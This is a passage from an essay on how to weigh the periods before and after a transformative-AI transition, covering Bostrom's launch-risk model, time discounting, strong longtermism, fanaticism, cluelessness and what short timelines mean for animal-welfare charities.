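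Another reader asked about distribution. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies scores the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 more years for the survivors. The reader thought almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous, but pointed out that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the first worse, because it may leave nobody alive. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These replies explain why someone might treat the two deals differently, but they all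 rely on considerations that a sum of life-years leaves out.

Other readers listed things that people value besides their own life-years, such as happy lives for their children, a world they can understand, and the survival of humanity. Bostrom answered that AI could help people understand the world, and that concern for ageing parents, which favours haste, may offset concern for children, which favours waiting. He agreed that the wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis. Leaving out this wish is the most serious of the three omissions, because no equally common wish offsets it. How strong it appears depends on how researchers ask about it. Schubert, Caviola and Faber found in 2019 that most people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in plain terms, but most did when told that the future would otherwise be long and very good.

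Bostrom treats failure as death, but a reader objected that a badly controlled superintelligence could leave people in lasting servitude, which may be worse. If failure were as bad as success is good, the undiscounted break-even risk would fall from 97% to about 49%. The later period's swing would double, because it would run from 1,400 terrible years to 1,400 good ones. The later period would therefore get more weight, and there would also be more reason for caution about launching.

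Bostrom told these readers that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but it may be part of a more plausible view. His results therefore best describe what someone should want if they care only about the length and quality of existing people's lives. For anyone who also cares about other things, the results cover only part of what matters.

### If possible people count

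On an impersonal view, the lives of people who might exist in the future also count, and the ratio becomes enormous. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom put the value of reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at at least a hundred times that of a million human lives. This requires the whole future to be worth at least 10 million billion lives, more than a million times the number of people alive today. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he would be extremely uneasy to see politicians take the claim literally. He therefore distrusts Bostrom's arithmetic as a guide to policy on either view.

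If the future is that large, the value of the earlier period barely affects the comparison, and the best time to launch is the one that gives humanity the best chance of surviving. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the risk of launching too early against the risk of another disaster during the wait. If waiting another year would raise the chance of a safe launch from 90% to 91%, and other disasters have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity in that year, waiting is better. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could still be rational for humanity to take, and warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk.

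Pure time preference would greatly reduce this ratio. At 3% a year, 10 million billion lives a thousand years from now count about as much as a thousand lives today. An astronomical ratio therefore depends on a discount rate close to zero as well as on a large future.

### Whether people can argue about the weights

Much of what sets the ratio is a matter of fact, although the 2022 commenter held that nobody can argue about the factors people choose. Doctors can study how far lifespans could grow, and forecasters can estimate a person's chance of reaching the transition. Someone who based their weight on a mistaken belief about either has a reason to revise that weight. Pure time preference is a better test of the commenter's claim, since two people can agree on all the facts and still discount the future differently.

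In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that when a person lives makes no difference to the value of their happiness. He allowed that it can be reasonable to prefer a nearer good because it is more certain, but this discounts for risk rather than time. Derek Parfit agreed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), pointing out that at a 5% discount rate, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He thought people accept such rates because they confuse time with things that often go with it, such as uncertainty or the greater wealth of later generations.

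Parfit also imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, but doesn't care at all about pain that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preferences can be consistent, but Parfit thought them irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain. If Parfit was right, a consistent weight can still be irrational, and discounting something only because it comes later looks open to the same objection. Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, argues instead that someone who really had such preferences, and held them coherently after full reflection, would not be making a mistake, however strange we found them.

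The economist Kenneth Arrow defended time preference on different grounds. If each generation had to give all later ones the same weight as itself, and investment kept yielding returns, the early generations would have to save an intolerable share of what they produce. Arrow thought that people are not morally required to do this and may give their own interests some priority. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has developed a related defence, in which people may favour the generations closest to them much as parents favour their own children.

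These arguments support partiality better than a constant discount on time. A parent who is partial to a child has no reason to care less about the child at sixty than at six, but a 3% annual discount rate would make a year of the child's life at sixty worth about four-fifths less than a year at six. The same rate would barely discount a stranger born next year, even though the parent has no special tie to them. The two approaches therefore give different weights, particularly for people who will live on both sides of the transition.

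Parfit was more open to discounting within a single life. He thought a person might reasonably care less about their distant future if they will share few memories, aims or traits with the person they become. This reason matters little over forty years but perhaps a great deal over 1,400. The discount depends on how much someone changes, not on the date, so a medicine that preserved people's memories and character would weaken the case for it.

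Some time preferences can also be criticized by the person's own standards. Bostrom describes a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water and then hesitates at the edge. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50% a minute to explain that hesitation, and nobody applies such a rate to the rest of their life. People who discount short delays this steeply might agree to launch superintelligence in ten years, postpone it when the day comes, and postpone it again at every later date, even though they never wanted to wait for ever.

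Once people have corrected their facts and removed such conflicts, they may still disagree about how partial to be or whether possible people count. Decision theory alone can't settle those questions, and to that extent the commenter was right. But a parent who puts family life before everything after the transition may do so because they doubt they will live that long, because they care less about later years, or because they love particular people who will be alive both before and after it. A friend could answer the first reason with a forecast and the second with Sidgwick's argument. The third is the hardest to dispute, but it also gives the parent a reason to care about the later period.

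## The argument that the later period should decide

A person who counts possible people and does not discount the future will give the later period an enormous weight. It is tempting to conclude that they can ignore the earlier period and judge whatever they do now by its effect on the later one. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Most of the expected value of the future lies in the later period.
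2. Some things people can do now would change that value in a predictable direction.
3. The best of those changes are worth more than anything people could do for the earlier period.
4. People should choose the option with the highest expected value.

Therefore, present actions are best judged by their effects on the later period. Whether premise 2 is true depends on how long an action's effects last. The other premises can be examined by assuming that some effects last.

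### Where the argument comes from

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost because humanity has not yet settled other stars. Even counting only biological humans, he got more than ten trillion for every second of delay. He nevertheless advised utilitarians to focus on minimizing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, rather than on developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of settlement by decades at most, so the chance of getting there at all matters far more than the date. By his figures, lowering the risk of failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

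Beckstead's doctoral dissertation in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), widened the goal from survival to the general course of civilization over millions, billions and trillions of years. He reasoned that humanity may last that long, which makes the expected value of the future astronomically great, and that some actions would shift civilization's course in "not-ridiculously-small ways". If so, doing what is best for that course matters most. His claim concerned only good and bad consequences and left other moral considerations aside.

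The most careful version comes from Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*. Strong longtermism holds that what matters most about present actions is how they affect the far future, which for Greaves and MacAskill begins about a century from now. Their axiological version, which concerns what is good rather than what people ought to do, has two clauses. Both apply to the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend charitable money or which career to choose:

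- Every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future.
- Every option that is close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

To support these clauses, Greaves and MacAskill compared insecticide-treated bednets with three ways of protecting the far future. Bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the expected number of future people, they used three figures. The lowest, 10¹⁴ (100 trillion), applies if humanity never settles space or creates conscious machines. The table gives the expected benefit of spending $100, in lives saved or the equivalent.

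| $100 spent on | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

Only the AI work beats bednets in every column, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there are no hard data on what such work achieves. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would eliminate at least 1% of that risk. They consider these figures cautious.

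The argument doesn't assume that creating more people is good. Wilkinson points out in *How to neglect the long term* that if vast numbers of people will live in the future whatever we do, a great deal depends on how well they live. Greaves and MacAskill argue similarly that a badly governed civilization run by a superintelligence could be as populous as a good one, so preventing it would improve lives rather than add them.

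### Moving the line to the transition

Many people alive today may see the transition, but almost none will see the far future as Greaves and MacAskill define it. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* presents Ege Erdil as an example of someone with long timelines, and his median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Moving the line between the periods from the 2120s to the 2040s makes premise 1 easier to defend, because it adds several decades to the later period. It also gives people alive now a stake in that period, which is the larger change.

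Bostrom considered in 2003 what this would mean for someone who takes a person-affecting view. If no one now alive will benefit from settling space, extinction would shorten each living person's life by about 40 years. That harm would be similar in scale to world poverty and disease, so reducing the risk would be very important but wouldn't override everything else. But if living people have even a 1% chance of surviving to enjoy the results, the expected benefit to them could still be astronomical. They would then also have a reason to hurry, because they must live long enough to benefit. A total utilitarian should always put safety before speed. Two people who both base their decisions on the later period can therefore disagree about whether to slow AI down.

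If only living people count, the argument depends heavily on the size of the risk, as Greaves and MacAskill's figures show. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. On the cautious assumptions, spending $1 billion on safety work saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, and bednets do about three times as much good per dollar. But they also cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median risk of 5%. At that risk, and with the same success in preventing catastrophes, saving a life costs $250, and safety work does sixteen times as much good per dollar as bednets. The argument can therefore succeed without counting future generations, but by a factor of sixteen rather than billions, and only if the risk is well above the cautious figure.

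Drawing the line between the periods closer to the present also makes the argument less vulnerable to discounting. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their case, but such a rate weakens the argument much less when the later period begins in ten years. With a 3% discount rate and the lifespans in Bostrom's 2026 model, the average living person can expect about 8 discounted years before the transition and 19 after it, provided the transition goes well. The later period still counts for more, but only a little over twice as much. An action that improves the later period would then have to improve it by more than about 0.4% to beat one that improves the earlier period by 1%.

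Dividing the periods at the transition can also change which period bednets mostly benefit. If the transition comes by 2045, a five-year-old whom a bednet saves this year will live most of her life after it. Greaves and MacAskill count her whole life as a near-future benefit, but this division puts most of it in the later period. Someone could therefore accept that later effects should decide and still give to malaria charities.

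### Why a large later period is not enough

Premise 1 alone is not enough to determine which of two actions is better. Suppose the later period is worth a million times as much as the earlier one, and one action improves the earlier period by 1% while another improves the later period by a tiny fraction. If that fraction is one part in a billion, the gain is worth a thousandth of the earlier period, so the first action is better. If it is one part in ten million, the gain is worth a tenth of the earlier period, so the second action is better. The two actions are equally good at one part in a hundred million.

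People who accept premise 1 often think the differences between actual projects are much smaller. One commenter on Manheim's Effective Altruism Forum post *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* wrote that the long-term future may hold 10³⁰ times as much value as the near term, but that it was highly implausible that any project is 10³⁰ times as effective as another. Another recalled a survey in which most leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, would not say that one of the movement's funds did even 100 times as much good per dollar as another. Part of the explanation is that near-term projects also have some effect on the long term, so the comparison is not between a large long-term effect and none.

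In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad distinguishes two ways the best option overall can also be nearly the best for the long term. In the first, which Thorstad calls swamping, the option's expected long-term benefit is larger than the short-term effect of any available option. In the second, the same option happens to be good for both the short term and the long term.

Suppose a government can either improve its schools, worth 10 points before the transition and 6 after it, or build a museum, worth 3 before and 4 after. Schools are better in both periods, and the value after the transition doesn't swamp the value before it, because schools are worth only 6 after and 10 before. Now add a research programme worth nothing before the transition and 500 after it. The programme's later value swamps the total value of either other option, so the government should choose it even though it helps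 no one before the transition.

Without the research programme, the choice of schools satisfies the first clause of strong longtermism but not the second. An official who looked only at the earlier period would choose just as well as one who looked only at the later period. Premise 3 is then false, and there is no special reason to let later effects decide. Thorstad concentrates on swamping because it would require people to give up options they would otherwise have thought best.

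### How many decisions the argument covers

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism only for the most important decisions, though they think it may hold more widely. Others go further, and Thorstad cites the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has suggested choosing even dinner-table topics to promote goals that track the value of the far future.

Thorstad thinks swamping is much rarer than this. His best case for it is the Space Guard Survey, in which NASA spent about $70 million to track some 95% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide. He assumes that such an asteroid hits the Earth about once in 6,000 centuries and that an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity. For a future of 10¹³ lives, the low end of his range, he estimates that the survey cost $7 per future life saved. This figure appears to leave out the rarity of impacts, which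 would raise the cost to about $42,000, roughly ten times that of saving a life with bednets. The survey beats bednets only if the future holds more than about 10¹⁴ lives, and even then only if a warning would let humanity survive. Many longtermists expect a future far larger than that, but even the best case for swamping depends on the estimated number of future lives.

Some of Thorstad's doubts about other decisions concern effects that fade or that nobody can predict. Another arises because people choose only among options they know about. Suppose a donor has $5,000 to prevent childhood blindness. Treating some group of seventeen children on particular days may greatly improve the course of history, but nobody could identify those children. In practice, the donor chooses among half a dozen charities, which probably differ mainly in how many children they keep from going blind. By contrast,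 a graduate with an offer from an AI safety group already knows of an option that might be far more valuable than the rest.

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) argue that the usual case for longtermism supports only a modest version. Minimal longtermism is the view that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to a few risks from technology, such as engineered pandemics and AI. Expansive longtermism adds that there are many other ways to improve the far future, that effects on the far future settle nearly every decision anyone makes, and that this would remain true even if more than half of world GDP went to such work. They think expansive longtermism may be true but find the arguments for it much more speculative.

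One of those arguments rests on the many social and economic variables that could affect the far future. A nutritious breakfast makes someone slightly more productive, which slightly raises economic growth, and growth probably has some effect, good or bad, on the next million years. If enough is at stake, that effect could matter more than how the breakfast tastes. Greaves and Tarsney reply that a person can accept the case for funding AI safety and still reject this argument. If a dollar for AI safety does a hundred times as much good as a dollar for bednets, breakfast's effect through productivity and growth could easily be too weak to matter. It would probably matter only if AI safety's advantage over bednets were many orders of magnitude larger.

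The size of the advantage also determines how much the world should spend on reducing existential risk if the argument is right. Greaves and Tarsney imagine that the world spends 0.001% of its GDP on this and the rest on consumption, and that each doubling of the risk budget does the same amount of good. If another dollar spent on risk now does ten times as much good as giving it to the world's poorest people, the best share of GDP to spend on risk is about 0.25%. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best share is about 71%. Greaves and Tarsney think reasonable people can hold views across this whole range.

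Prominent longtermists have not asked for anything close to 71%. One of Manheim's commenters notes that Toby Ord suggested a target of about 0.1% of GDP. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if 10% of world GDP already went to the best long-term projects.

The minimal version is the safer conclusion. It implies that someone who expects the transition within their lifetime should consider how a career or a large donation would affect the later period, but need not do so for minor everyday choices.

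### Small chances of enormous value

Premise 4 can lead to strange choices when the probabilities are tiny. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, so a person who maximizes expected value will take it, even though it will almost certainly save no one and the thousand will die. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for a willingness to take such gambles however small the chance of success.

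Beckstead admits that the simplest assumptions supporting his thesis imply fanaticism, an extreme form of it in which any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, beats any chance of a finite one. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism conflicts with other principles that seem obvious. He has no solution, and recommends that people keep using their inconsistent principles "tastefully" until somebody finds a better set.

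Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas later showed why fanaticism is hard to avoid. Someone with a guaranteed benefit is offered a vastly larger but slightly less probable one in exchange, and similar offers follow until the chance of winning is minute. If they accept every exchange and their preferences are transitive, they must prefer the last gamble to the guaranteed benefit. To avoid this, they have to refuse at some point, and there no prize, however large, can make up for a tiny loss of probability. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that avoiding fanaticism may have unacceptable implications, though they still regard it as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

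They also reply that the chances are not so small. On their cautious estimate, spending $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. People wear helmets and seatbelts to reduce risks of about one in a million, which is roughly the risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. This reply works well for governments but less well for individuals. A donor who gives $10,000 has about a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that few ordinary decisions depend on such small chances. Fastening a seatbelt for a one-mile drive lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion. But if the risk of catastrophe is 5% instead of 0.1%, the donor's chance rises to one in 200 million, which is higher than the chance that the seatbelt prevents a death.

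### From the best option to what people ought to do

Even if the four premises show which option is best, people may not be obliged to choose it. Most people think they may spend money on their own children that would do more good elsewhere, and that they may not kill one person to save two. Greaves and MacAskill try to get from "best" to "ought" with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. As Thornley's *Summary* of their paper puts it, people should choose one of the best options when three conditions hold:

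- Some options have much better effects than all the others.
- Choosing one of them has a comparatively small personal cost.
- Choosing it breaks no serious moral rule.

Greaves and MacAskill support this with examples such as wartime, when people may lose the freedom to live with their families or to avoid danger. They think all three conditions hold for someone deciding where to send money they have already set aside for charity, and for a graduate choosing between development economics and AI safety. They are less sure how much people should give in total, though they think hardly anyone in a rich country is near the limit of what could be morally required of them.

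The condition about personal sacrifice limits the duties that the stakes-sensitivity argument can establish for the people Salamon described in 2022. A person who gives up having children because of AI risk is making one of the largest sacrifices of their life. The argument therefore doesn't establish a duty to do so, even if it would be best for the later period.

The condition about moral rules has to stop people from committing atrocities for the sake of a distant future. Greaves and MacAskill think rules against such acts are absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to do about as much good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argued in a comment on Manheim's post that the rule exists because atrocities almost never bring the promised benefits, whether they are two years away or a million. Another commenter replied that a better school lunch could never justify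 torturing hundreds of thousands of people, but that nobody has shown any such limit for the far future. That is a fair worry about relying on the track record alone, because in an expected-value calculation a large enough prize can make up for the lower chance of success that a bad record implies.

In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen (2022) objects to the idea that high enough stakes create a duty. Many philosophers think that no number of headaches could justify letting one person die. On such views, what people should do depends on how much each person stands to gain or lose, not only on the total at stake. Heikkinen thinks these philosophers would save one person's life even if letting that person die would prevent every broken fingernail in the history of the universe, which could add up to an enormous amount of harm.

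In one of his cases, Sarah has $1 million to give. She can fund cash transfers that would certainly help about a thousand very poor households, or she can fund MIRI, which would have a tiny chance of greatly helping a vast number of future people. If a person's claim to be helped gets weaker as the help becomes less likely to work, each future person has a very weak claim. Sarah should then fund the cash transfers, even if funding MIRI would do more good in expectation.

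Greaves and MacAskill answer that people can have duties even when nobody gains much from what they do. One Briton's decision to fight in the Second World War would have made almost no difference to any particular person's prospects, and the same is true of one person's vote. Yet at least some people in such positions have a duty to act. Heikkinen replies that small benefits can create duties when nothing more important competes with them. A citizen may have a duty to vote, but not if it means leaving someone to die on the way to the polling station. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their examples may differ from a choice between the near and far future, because none of the examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

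Heikkinen concedes that absolute priority for identified people would mean sacrificing any number of unidentified lives to save one, so he assumes that MIRI's advantage in expected value isn't overwhelming. Strong longtermists usually think it is, so his objection is strongest against someone who believes the advantage is modest. An early transition only partly answers the objection. It puts living people at risk of death, so their claims are as serious as any, but a donation still changes each person's chance of survival very little.

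### Giving each period its own share

Manheim would rather change the weights than defend the argument. He finds it equally hard to accept that a vast future should count for almost everything and that a discount rate should make the distant future almost worthless. His "regular longtermism" gives the entire long-term future about the same weight as the near term. In the two-period sum, this means setting a equal to b, where each weight applies to the total value of its period. The argument then fails at premise 1, because the later period no longer holds most of the value.

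Yudkowsky thought no utilitarian could justify such a balance. If future people matter at all to the part of a person that cares about numbers, he wrote, they will matter far more than the present. He suspected that the equal weights came from a truce between that part and others that want things like ice cream. He had no objection to the truce, or to people devoting a quarter, half or three-quarters of themselves to the long term. Manheim agreed that his own intuitions had produced the conclusion, but saw no reason to treat impartial utilitarianism as more correct than what people care about.

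Dividing effort equally is different from weighting the periods equally. A commenter recalled a talk in which Ord made this point with three projects. Suppose project A is worth 10 points in the later period and nothing in the earlier one, C is the reverse, and B is worth 7 in each. Splitting money equally between A and C yields 5 points in each period, but someone who weights the periods equally should put everything into B, which yields 7 in each.

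Manheim expects that his view would still recommend far more work on existential risk than anyone does now, but this doesn't follow from equal weights alone. Suppose the earlier period and the whole later period are each worth the lives of the 8 billion people alive today. Spending $1 billion on bednets saves 250,000 people, or about 0.003% of the earlier period's value. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, the same sum spent on AI safety protects 0.001% of the later period's value, so bednets do about three times as much good. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, AI safety does sixteen times as much good as bednets. These ratios are the same as when only living people count, because in both cases the later period is worth 8 billion lives. Someone with equal weights therefore needs to know how dangerous the transition is before choosing between them, while a strong longtermist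 would fund AI safety at either level of risk.

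## Whether present effects survive the transition

The argument for judging present actions by their effects on the later period assumes that people can change that period in predictable ways. Most of what people do leaves no visible trace after a century, and transformative AI could erase many of the remaining traces within years. Even a lasting effect is no reason to act if nobody can tell whether it will do good or harm.

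### Effects that fade

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is what he calls "rapid diminution". Almost any action could have an enormous long-term effect, but the probability of such effects may fall faster than their size grows, so that they add little to the action's expected value. If an action's long-term effect follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance that it saves more than fifty lives is below one in a million, and the chance that it saves billions is negligible.

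The result depends on the shape of the curve, and a curve with fatter tails would leave more value in the extreme cases. Thorstad doesn't claim that all actions follow a bell curve, so he turns to historical evidence. Economists who study persistence look for events whose effects are still measurable generations later, and they often find no lasting effects where they expected large ones. About half a century after American bombers attacked Japan and Vietnam, the worst-hit areas did not differ significantly from the least-hit in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

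Some effects do seem to have lasted. Researchers have linked the plough to a sharper division of labour between men and women, and the African slave trade to low trust in the regions it hit hardest. Thorstad replies that such findings are rare, that other researchers dispute many of them, and that most of these events also mattered enormously at the time.

The two Japanese cities are weaker evidence than they look. A growing city that takes ten years to regain its old size may stay ten years behind where it would have been, as one critic pointed out to Thorstad. Most of the loss would then come after the population had recovered.

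### Effects that cancel

Other effects may last but be about as likely to do harm as good. Thorstad calls this "washing out". A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government, or her chief opponent. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western history, but it is still hard to say whether the change was for the better.

Thorstad adapts a formula from economics to show how far a forecast should move someone who starts with no idea whether an action will help or harm. If the forecast benefit is s, the expected benefit is D·s, where

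D = 1 / (1 + noise² / spread²).

The noise is the typical size of the forecast's error, and the spread is how widely the person thinks the true effects of such actions vary. If the noise is ten times the spread, D is about 0.01, and a forecast of 1,000 lives saved still counts as about 10. D rises with the spread, so someone who thinks that actions differ hugely in their long-term value should discount forecasts less.

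Long-range forecasts are probably very noisy. Few researchers have checked predictions over even 20 or 30 years, and the results are mixed. Thorstad knows of no checks over centuries outside a few sciences, and most professional forecasters decline to predict that far ahead. Value is also harder to predict than any single quantity. Researchers can estimate how many malaria deaths bednets will prevent, but the nets also affect population, economic growth and what governments provide.

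A near transition makes the problem somewhat easier, because some of the relevant forecasts cover ten years rather than a thousand. Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that in the best-known study of political and economic predictions, experts' accuracy fell towards chance within five years but stayed significantly above it. But those experts were predicting a world much like their own, and people thinking about life after the transition can't assume that it will be much like theirs.

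At least one plan to influence AI has already gone wrong. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful, but they lost their influence on its board in 2023. Thorstad thinks their money may turn out to have funded the development of dangerous systems.

### Options and consequences nobody has thought of

Thorstad's third reason for doubt is option unawareness, the problem of the donor who can't identify the children whose treatment would change history. Most options do little for the distant future. The billions that are physically possible probably include at least one that would do a lot, but a person who knows of only a dozen options may not know of any that would.

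One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that donors need only one such option and already have it in asteroid tracking. Thorstad accepts that asteroid surveys escape all three problems, since astronomers can predict orbits centuries ahead and a species that avoids extinction may last a very long time. Anyone with a dollar to give can donate it to a group that helps track asteroids. If that dollar does more good in the long run than it would do in the short run at the best malaria charity, later effects determine every choice about where to donate, no matter how many other projects' effects fade or wash out.

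The logic is sound, but an early transition weakens the premise. By Thorstad's figures, a large asteroid has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of hitting the Earth in the next ten years. If superintelligence then takes over asteroid monitoring, a donation today buys only ten years of protection. Another reader made a similar point and added that existing surveys may already have enough money. Most longtermists prefer to fund work on AI anyway, and Thorstad's doubts about that work are harder to answer.

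People may also be unaware of the consequences of the options they do know. In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness. Helping a stranger across the road may change who meets whom, and so who is born, but nothing suggests that this will make history better rather than worse. In such cases of simple cluelessness, a person can treat the unknown effects as cancelling out. Complex cluelessness is more troubling, because there are real reasons to expect each of two acts to turn out better than the other in the long run, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Faster economic growth, for example, might pay for more safety research or bring dangerous technology sooner. Thorstad reports that Greaves thought people should not exaggerate how often complex cluelessness occurs in everyday life.

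DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, and that expected values which allow for this are too imprecise to rank one strategy above another. Suppose we can justify saying only that a grant to an AI lab does somewhere between 100 units less good than bednets and 500 units more. A donor would then have no justification for picking the midpoint and funding the lab. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. The conclusion covers only impartial altruism, so a parent can still have good reason to protect their own children.

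Washing out and complex cluelessness therefore lead to different advice. If unknown later effects cancel, a person can ignore them and choose by what happens before the transition. If nobody can say whether they cancel, ignoring them is also a guess, because bednets have effects after the transition too. Someone who wants to ignore the later period on impartial grounds has to show that its effects wash out, not only that they are unknown.

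### How long a difference has to last

Tarsney measures how much the effects of present actions can fade before the case for focusing on the long term fails. He compares spending $1 million on public health programmes, which would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it to raise the chance that civilization survives the next thousand years. To keep his estimate low, he assumes that humanity could raise this chance by one percentage point if it worked on nothing else for the thousand years. The $1 million buys a tiny share of that labour and the same share of the gain, so it raises the chance of survival by one in 50 trillion.

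Later events can cancel the effect of even a successful intervention. A civilization that survives because of the money may still die out later. If humanity does not survive, another intelligent species may evolve and take its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether the money worked. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events. If they occur at a rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), so r works like a discount rate.

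If civilization stays on Earth and produces a value of v each year, and the money raises its chance of survival by p, the expected gain is

p·v · ∫ e^(−rt) dt,

where the integral runs until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Unless r is extremely small, this is about p·v/r. Tarsney sets v at 6 billion years of healthy life per year. The survival project then beats the health programmes only if r is below 0.000000012, or about one nullifying event in 83 million years. If people settle other stars, much more value depends on their survival, and the threshold rises to 0.000135, or one event in about 7,400 years.

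A civilization confined to one planet is unlikely to be that stable, but the threshold depends on the cautious estimate of what $1 million can do. If $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving civilization, and future life in the solar system is worth a hundred times as much as today's, the survival project does more good even if a nullifying event occurs about every 170 years.

Uncertainty about r also favours the survival project, because a small chance of great stability adds a lot to the average. If r is almost certainly one in a thousand but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being one in a million, a difference lasts about 2,000 years on average instead of 1,000. Tarsney assumes a one-in-a-thousand chance of space settlement and, if it happens, the same chance that r is one in a million. These two chances alone make the survival project 47 times as good as the health programmes.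 He is uneasy about this result because the project's advantage may depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less.

In Tarsney's model, an improvement has to last, and the world must be unlikely to reach the same state without it. He suspects that reforms of values and institutions meet both conditions less well than preventing extinction does, because later generations can undo the reforms or adopt them on their own. His model starts a thousand years from now, but someone who expects transformative AI in ten or twenty years can apply the same reasoning sooner, since the transition may itself be the nullifying event for most present projects.

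### Cage-free pledges after the transition

Animal charities spend much of their effort persuading companies to promise better conditions for farm animals, and they expect the benefits to last for decades. In July 2025 Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, who mostly think about AI, advised these charities on how transformative AI should change their plans. They distinguished between a "normal(ish)" era, which resembles today's world apart from foreseeable changes, and a "transformed" era, in which AI has upended almost everything.

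A method that works before transformative AI may fail after it. A promise by McDonald's to buy only cage-free eggs will do little once the company has disappeared or nobody keeps hens in cages. Vaintrob and West therefore advised charities to count a project's effects after the transition as roughly zero, unless they have a specific reason to expect those effects to last.

An earlier evaluation of the charity Anima International's work in Poland estimated that companies' pledges stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West roughly re-estimated this at 9 years after allowing for AI. They called their model oversimplified and didn't strongly endorse it, and they spent only two or three days on the review. They were more confident that charities should apply some discount of this kind, even one as simple as 10% a year.

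This discount accounts for a further 10% chance each year that the project has stopped making a difference. It does not reflect impatience, because a hen's suffering in 2045 counts as much as a hen's suffering today.

A hypothetical project shows how strongly the discount rate penalizes delay. If it spares one animal a year for thirty years, it spares 30 in total. If the first year counts in full and each later year counts for 10% less than the one before, the discounted total is about 9.6. If the project takes ten years to start but still ends in year thirty, it spares 20 animals, or about 3.1 after discounting. The delay removes a third of the undiscounted benefit and about two-thirds of the discounted benefit.

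One reader thought zero was too low an estimate for effects after the shift, and listed six possible worlds in 2050. In three of them, the McDonald's pledge no longer matters because people have no bodies, eat different food or no longer want McDonald's. The pledge could survive in the other three, where McDonald's outlives the upheaval, AI changes things about as much as the internet did, or AGI never arrives. West replied that companies already use a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to break their pledges, and that a transformed economy would give them a better one.

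Another reader pointed out that the pledge might become worthless even if McDonald's kept it. If automation makes people rich enough, they may pay for cage-free eggs without any campaign. The pledge would then fail Tarsney's second condition, because the world would end up in the same state with or without it.

Counting later effects as zero still leaves out some expected value. Suppose a pledge would bring ten years of benefits before the transition and twenty after it. If it has a 20% chance of surviving the transition and still making a difference, the later years add an expected four years of benefits to the earlier ten. That is too much to ignore, though it may not change which campaign is best.

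### Which animal projects are fast enough

If only the years before the transition count, speed matters as much as scale. Hazo's *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* compares how soon different projects start to help animals. American beef cattle are 18 to 22 months old at slaughter, so farmers have already set much of the supply for that period, and persuading people to eat less beef may not help any cattle before then. Chickens live only a few weeks, but producers breed them through several generations of parent stock, which delays the response to lower demand.

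Cage-free barns can take months or years to build, and slower-growing chicken breeds need new breeding flocks. Cultivated meat has no industrial production yet, according to Hazo, and may come too late. A machine that stuns animals before slaughter can help as soon as a plant installs it. Since a few slaughterhouses serve many farms, one machine can reach many animals. The Shrimp Welfare Project gives stunners directly to shrimp producers, so it doesn't have to wait for a supermarket to change its suppliers.

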